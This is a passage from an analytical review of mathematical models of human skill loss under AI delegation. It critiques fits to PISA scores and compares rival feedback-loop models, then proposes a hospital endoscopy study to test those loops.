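Here k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the model's maximum likelihood. A lower AIC indicates a better fit after a penalty for extra parameters. All four models had two parameters, so their AICs differed only because of fit. The rival models' AICs were 1.7 to 4.6 points higher than the new model's. Since a gap of Δ corresponds to a likelihood ratio of exp(Δ/2), the data were between 2.3 and 10 times as probable under the new model as under its rivals.

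That is modest evidence from seven points, and the comparison was uneven because the other curves depend only on time, while the new model also used the adoption data. A straight line relating scores to adoption would have been a fairer comparison, because it uses the same data without any of the proposed dynamics.

The four models differ far more in what they predict would happen if AI were withdrawn. According to Park and colleagues, the three rival models predict eventual recovery, while theirs predicts almost none once capability has fallen far enough. The PISA data include no period when AI was withdrawn or capability collapsed. On the scale of Park and colleagues' model, average capability fell only from 0.64 to 0.60, far from the values near zero where recovery would be slow.

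*PISA 2025* (Downes, 2026) reports that reading and mathematics scores declined sharply across the OECD in 2025. This does little to help choose among the four fitted curves, because all of them predict a further fall.

#### Fifteen countries and 102 scores

The seven averages could not determine the learning rate α, since values from 0.0001 to 0.1 fitted about equally well. Park and colleagues therefore added data from 15 countries, 102 scores in all, and used each country's internet adoption for D. Adoption differed widely between countries, which narrowed α to a 95% interval of 0.008 to 0.038.

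The model accounted for 94.6% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.946). Much of that variation may be lasting differences between countries. If so, a forecast that every country keeps its first score would also have a high R².

Two rival models fitted more closely but used more parameters. Park and colleagues preferred their own because it had the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which replaces the 2k in the AIC with k log n, where n is the number of observations. Their model scored 521, compared with 541 for separate straight lines and 547 for exponential decay. They counted three parameters, α, β and a factor that converts capability into test scores. But an equation for change also needs a starting value for each country. Counting these as 15 more parameters adds 15 × log 102, or about 69, and raises the BIC to 590, which is worse than either rival's score.

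The fit also leaves out the model's second equation, in which falling capability leads to more delegation, because Park and colleagues supplied adoption as data. The scores therefore provide no evidence about γ, δ or K, or about whether the loop exists. The fit tests only whether a particular equation can reproduce mathematics scores from internet adoption.

Internet adoption is also an indirect measure of delegation. Most of the record predates the widespread use of generative AI, and pupils can use the internet to practise mathematics as well as to avoid it. If scores fell because of curriculum changes that coincided with the spread of the internet, the fit would compensate by raising β. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish a cause.

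They also estimated β for exam performance, endoscopy, navigation and flying. Each estimate fitted one parameter to one observed decline, so it could not test the equation. One of the studies behind these estimates gives better evidence for the role of practice. Students who could get answers from GPT-4 later did worse without it, while those who received only hints did not.

#### How permanent the loss would be

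Park and colleagues write that people who had lost all capability would need about 2,000 time units to regain half of it, even with AI removed. Solving their first equation with D set to zero gives about 92 time units, because learning speeds up as capability returns. Under full delegation, capability also takes about 92 time units to fall from 0.8 to 0.05.

They also warn that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover. But if the rates fitted to the school data are yearly, ten years of full delegation would lower capability only from 0.64 to 0.61, and eight years without delegation would restore it.

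Recovery is harder if AI remains available, because people whose capability is below K start delegating again. Any lasting trap therefore depends mainly on the second equation, which was not tested against the school data.

### Two other models of lost capability

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, add the quality of the data on which AI systems train. The concern is that people who rely on AI think less and write less that is original, so later systems learn from poorer data. Without outside inputs and with some constants merged, their equations are

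dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH

dQ/dt = cH − duM

dM/dt = eQ − fuM

where H is human cognition, Q data quality, M model capability and u the share of thinking that people hand over to AI.

For any fixed u above zero, the equations as written by Wu and colleagues are linear and have a single equilibrium, which is always stable and changes smoothly with u. They therefore lack the critical u that Wu and colleagues describe, at which a healthy equilibrium gives way to a degenerate one. Model capability also has no effect on human cognition in the equations, although the paper's diagram shows one. The only loop between variables runs from data quality to model capability and back, and it is balancing. Wu and colleagues present the model as conceptual and did not fit it to data, but they offer testable predictions, such as that text by people who rely more on AI becomes less varied.

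Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, makes the assumption behind a collapse explicit. Adaptive capacity z is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and s is the amount of independent exploration that people do. With p for the exponent, the equation is

dz/dt = ηs zᵖ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

If p is above 1, people learn more from each hour of exploration when capacity is already high, for instance because they have mentors and established routines. Capacity can then collapse and stay low after AI use ends. If p is below 1, capacity recovers smoothly. Battu adds that the result reverses if AI encourages exploration, for example by suggesting competing hypotheses instead of finished answers.

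In Battu's illustration, p is 2, η is 4, ρ is 1, and exploration falls from 0.85 to 0.25 as AI use rises from 0 to 1. High capacity becomes impossible once AI use passes 0.58. The table compares this version with one in which p is 0.5 and ρ is raised to 1.26 to compensate. It shows where capacity settles at each level of AI use:

| AI use | Capacity if p = 2 | Capacity if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
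| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0 again, after a long period at 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

A researcher with data only from the first two rows would find that both versions fit, but one then predicts permanent collapse and the other predicts a partial loss that people can reverse.

### From short records to confident errors

The danger of using a filter on such models rests on a chain of premises:

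1. Records of human influence are short and indirect.
2. Models with different feedback loops fit these records about equally well.
3. A filter assumes that one set of loops is right.
4. The filter's stated uncertainty shrinks as data arrive, even if those loops are wrong.
5. The filter may therefore become confident in a wrong forecast.

The seven PISA averages illustrate the shortage of data. Kulveit and colleagues also note that there is often no external reference point for measuring how well a society's institutions serve people. They suggest indicators such as AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Some records, such as statistics on labour's share of US income, go back more than a century. But nearly all of that century passed without AI that could replace most human work, so these records contain little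 information about how people and institutions respond to it. Detailed logs of AI use could soon provide much more data, although they would record delegation better than influence.

Battu's two exponents support the premise about fit, as do the small gaps between the curves for the school tests. The premise does not hold for every set of loops or kind of data. The 15-country comparison narrowed α considerably, and a similar comparison might rule out some loops, but only if it included places where the rival models' predictions differ. Adding more countries with moderate AI use would do little to distinguish Battu's two versions, whose predictions agree there.

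The most practical objection is that a modeller need not assume a single set of loops, and can instead run several models or add an error term. Neither remedy is complete. Model weighting can favour one model more strongly than the evidence justifies, and a flexible error term is confounded with the parameters. All the models may also omit the same response, such as a political movement that does not yet exist.

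The claim about shrinking uncertainty applies mainly to filters with constant parameters, and even these remain uncertain when they have very little data. The seven school averages left α almost undetermined, so a filter would hardly have become overconfident about it. Overconfidence is a greater risk when monthly or daily data replace a test held every few years, because the stated uncertainty then shrinks much faster than evidence about the loops accumulates.

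Even if all four premises hold, it follows only that a confident error is possible. That possibility matters most when a decision depends on conditions outside the record, such as much heavier reliance on AI or its sudden withdrawal.

The argument concerns a failure that could occur if researchers used a filter to update a model of AI-driven disempowerment with society-wide data. No one appears to have published such a filter. Park and colleagues fitted all their data at once, and Sahoo lists a statistical fit to more than 30 years of institutional data as future work. Karpovich uses the most similar technique, an ensemble method, but applies it to a model that is not about AI.

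### False alarm and false reassurance

The error can go in either direction. Suppose AI use has reached 0.3 and capacity would recover smoothly, but the filter assumes an exponent of 2. It then predicts that capacity will disappear permanently if AI use passes 0.58. If the exponent is really 2 and the filter assumes 0.5, it predicts that people can always reverse the loss. Both filters fit the same record, so their fit doesn't make either prediction more credible.

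False reassurance could lead a society to let training programmes close and experienced staff leave before it learns that it still needs them. A false alarm also has drawbacks. Park and colleagues estimate that doing 20% of tasks without AI would raise capability from 0.16 to 0.31 in their simulations, but in medicine such a rule could lead to missed diagnoses if AI makes doctors more accurate. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that limiting AI often means giving up benefits, and that countries that impose limits alone may fall behind.

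Giving false reassurance more weight than false alarms is reasonable if disempowerment is likely to be permanent, but the models differ on how likely that is. A response to a false alarm may also be hard to undo. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with the power to protect culture from AI could use that power to control what citizens say and believe.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Jedlička notes that people who expect a technological threshold may mobilise to prevent it. If they succeed, a correct warning will later look like a false alarm. Reassurance that was correct when given may also become wrong if it persuades people to stop paying attention. Forecasts therefore can't be judged only by comparing them with outcomes, and forecasters also need to state in advance what would happen with and without a response.

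### A test of rival loops

Endoscopy would be a good profession for a first test because researchers can measure skill in it directly. Park and colleagues cite a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who found 21% fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they worked without AI after 12 weeks of using it.

Researchers could follow 40 hospitals for two years. Each month, they would record the share of examinations that use AI (D) and measure doctors' unaided skill (H) on a standard set of recorded examinations. They would run a separate filter for each of four models:

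| Model | Response to a loss of unaided skill |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing loop only | Doctors rely on AI more |
| Lasting brake | Hospitals notice the loss and reduce reliance on AI |
| Weakening brake | Hospitals respond less as their remaining skill declines |
| AI as a teacher | No loss occurs at first, because using AI adds to practice |

The first model could use Park and colleagues' equations. To model the lasting brake, researchers would subtract κD(H₀ − H) from the delegation equation whenever H is below H₀, the skill level before AI. The constant κ sets the strength of the response. Multiplying this term by H gives the weakening brake, which represents Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people lose the means to resist.

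#### The error term

The equation for skill would include an error term that persists from month to month. Part of the error would be common to all hospitals, so that a change in national training rules would not necessarily be mistaken for an effect of AI. Researchers would set the error's typical size and persistence from records made before AI arrived, because an unrestricted error could reproduce the results of any of the four models. A separate term in the observation equation would account for changes in the difficulty of the skill test.

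The restriction on the error is an assumption, so researchers should repeat the analysis with an error twice as large and report which conclusions change.

#### Checks before and during the study

Before collecting data, the researchers would run twin experiments, in which each of the four models in turn generates synthetic data and all four are fitted to it. If the wrong models fit as well as the model that generated the data, the study needs more variation between hospitals or a longer record.

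They would then publish their tests and the forecasts of each model before the results are known:

- **Information.** A random half of the hospitals receives its monthly skill results, and the other half does not. The model with only a reinforcing loop predicts no difference in AI use. Both models with a brake predict that informed hospitals will reduce AI use when skill falls, but the weakening brake predicts a smaller reduction where skill is already low.
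- **Withdrawal.** Randomly chosen hospitals stop using AI for three months, provided that patient safety allows it. Each model forecasts how quickly unaided skill will recover.
- **Trainees.** A group of beginners learns without AI. In Battu's equation, capacity grows about 60 times as fast from a starting level of 0.1 if p is 0.5 as it does if p is 2. This difference is large enough to test without waiting for a collapse.
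- **Accuracy.** Each model makes 20 forecasts with 90% intervals. If the intervals are right and the forecasts independent, six or more misses have a probability of about 1%, so researchers would reject a model with that many.

Forecasts for hospitals in the same month are not independent, because one unusually hard test would affect them all. The 20 forecasts should therefore come from different periods and use averages across hospitals. The result for trainees should also be interpreted carefully, because trainees learn from experienced colleagues. A profession that had lost its skills would have no such teachers and might recover more slowly.

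Even a clear result for endoscopy would not show how the economy, culture and the state affect one another. No one can assign political systems at random, but countries are adopting AI at different speeds and under different rules. For each country, researchers could register forecasts of how job losses will affect votes, regulation and company lobbying. If job losses lead to stricter rules that remain in force, that would be evidence for a balancing loop. If companies use their profits from AI to get those rules repealed, that would be evidence for the reinforcing loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe.
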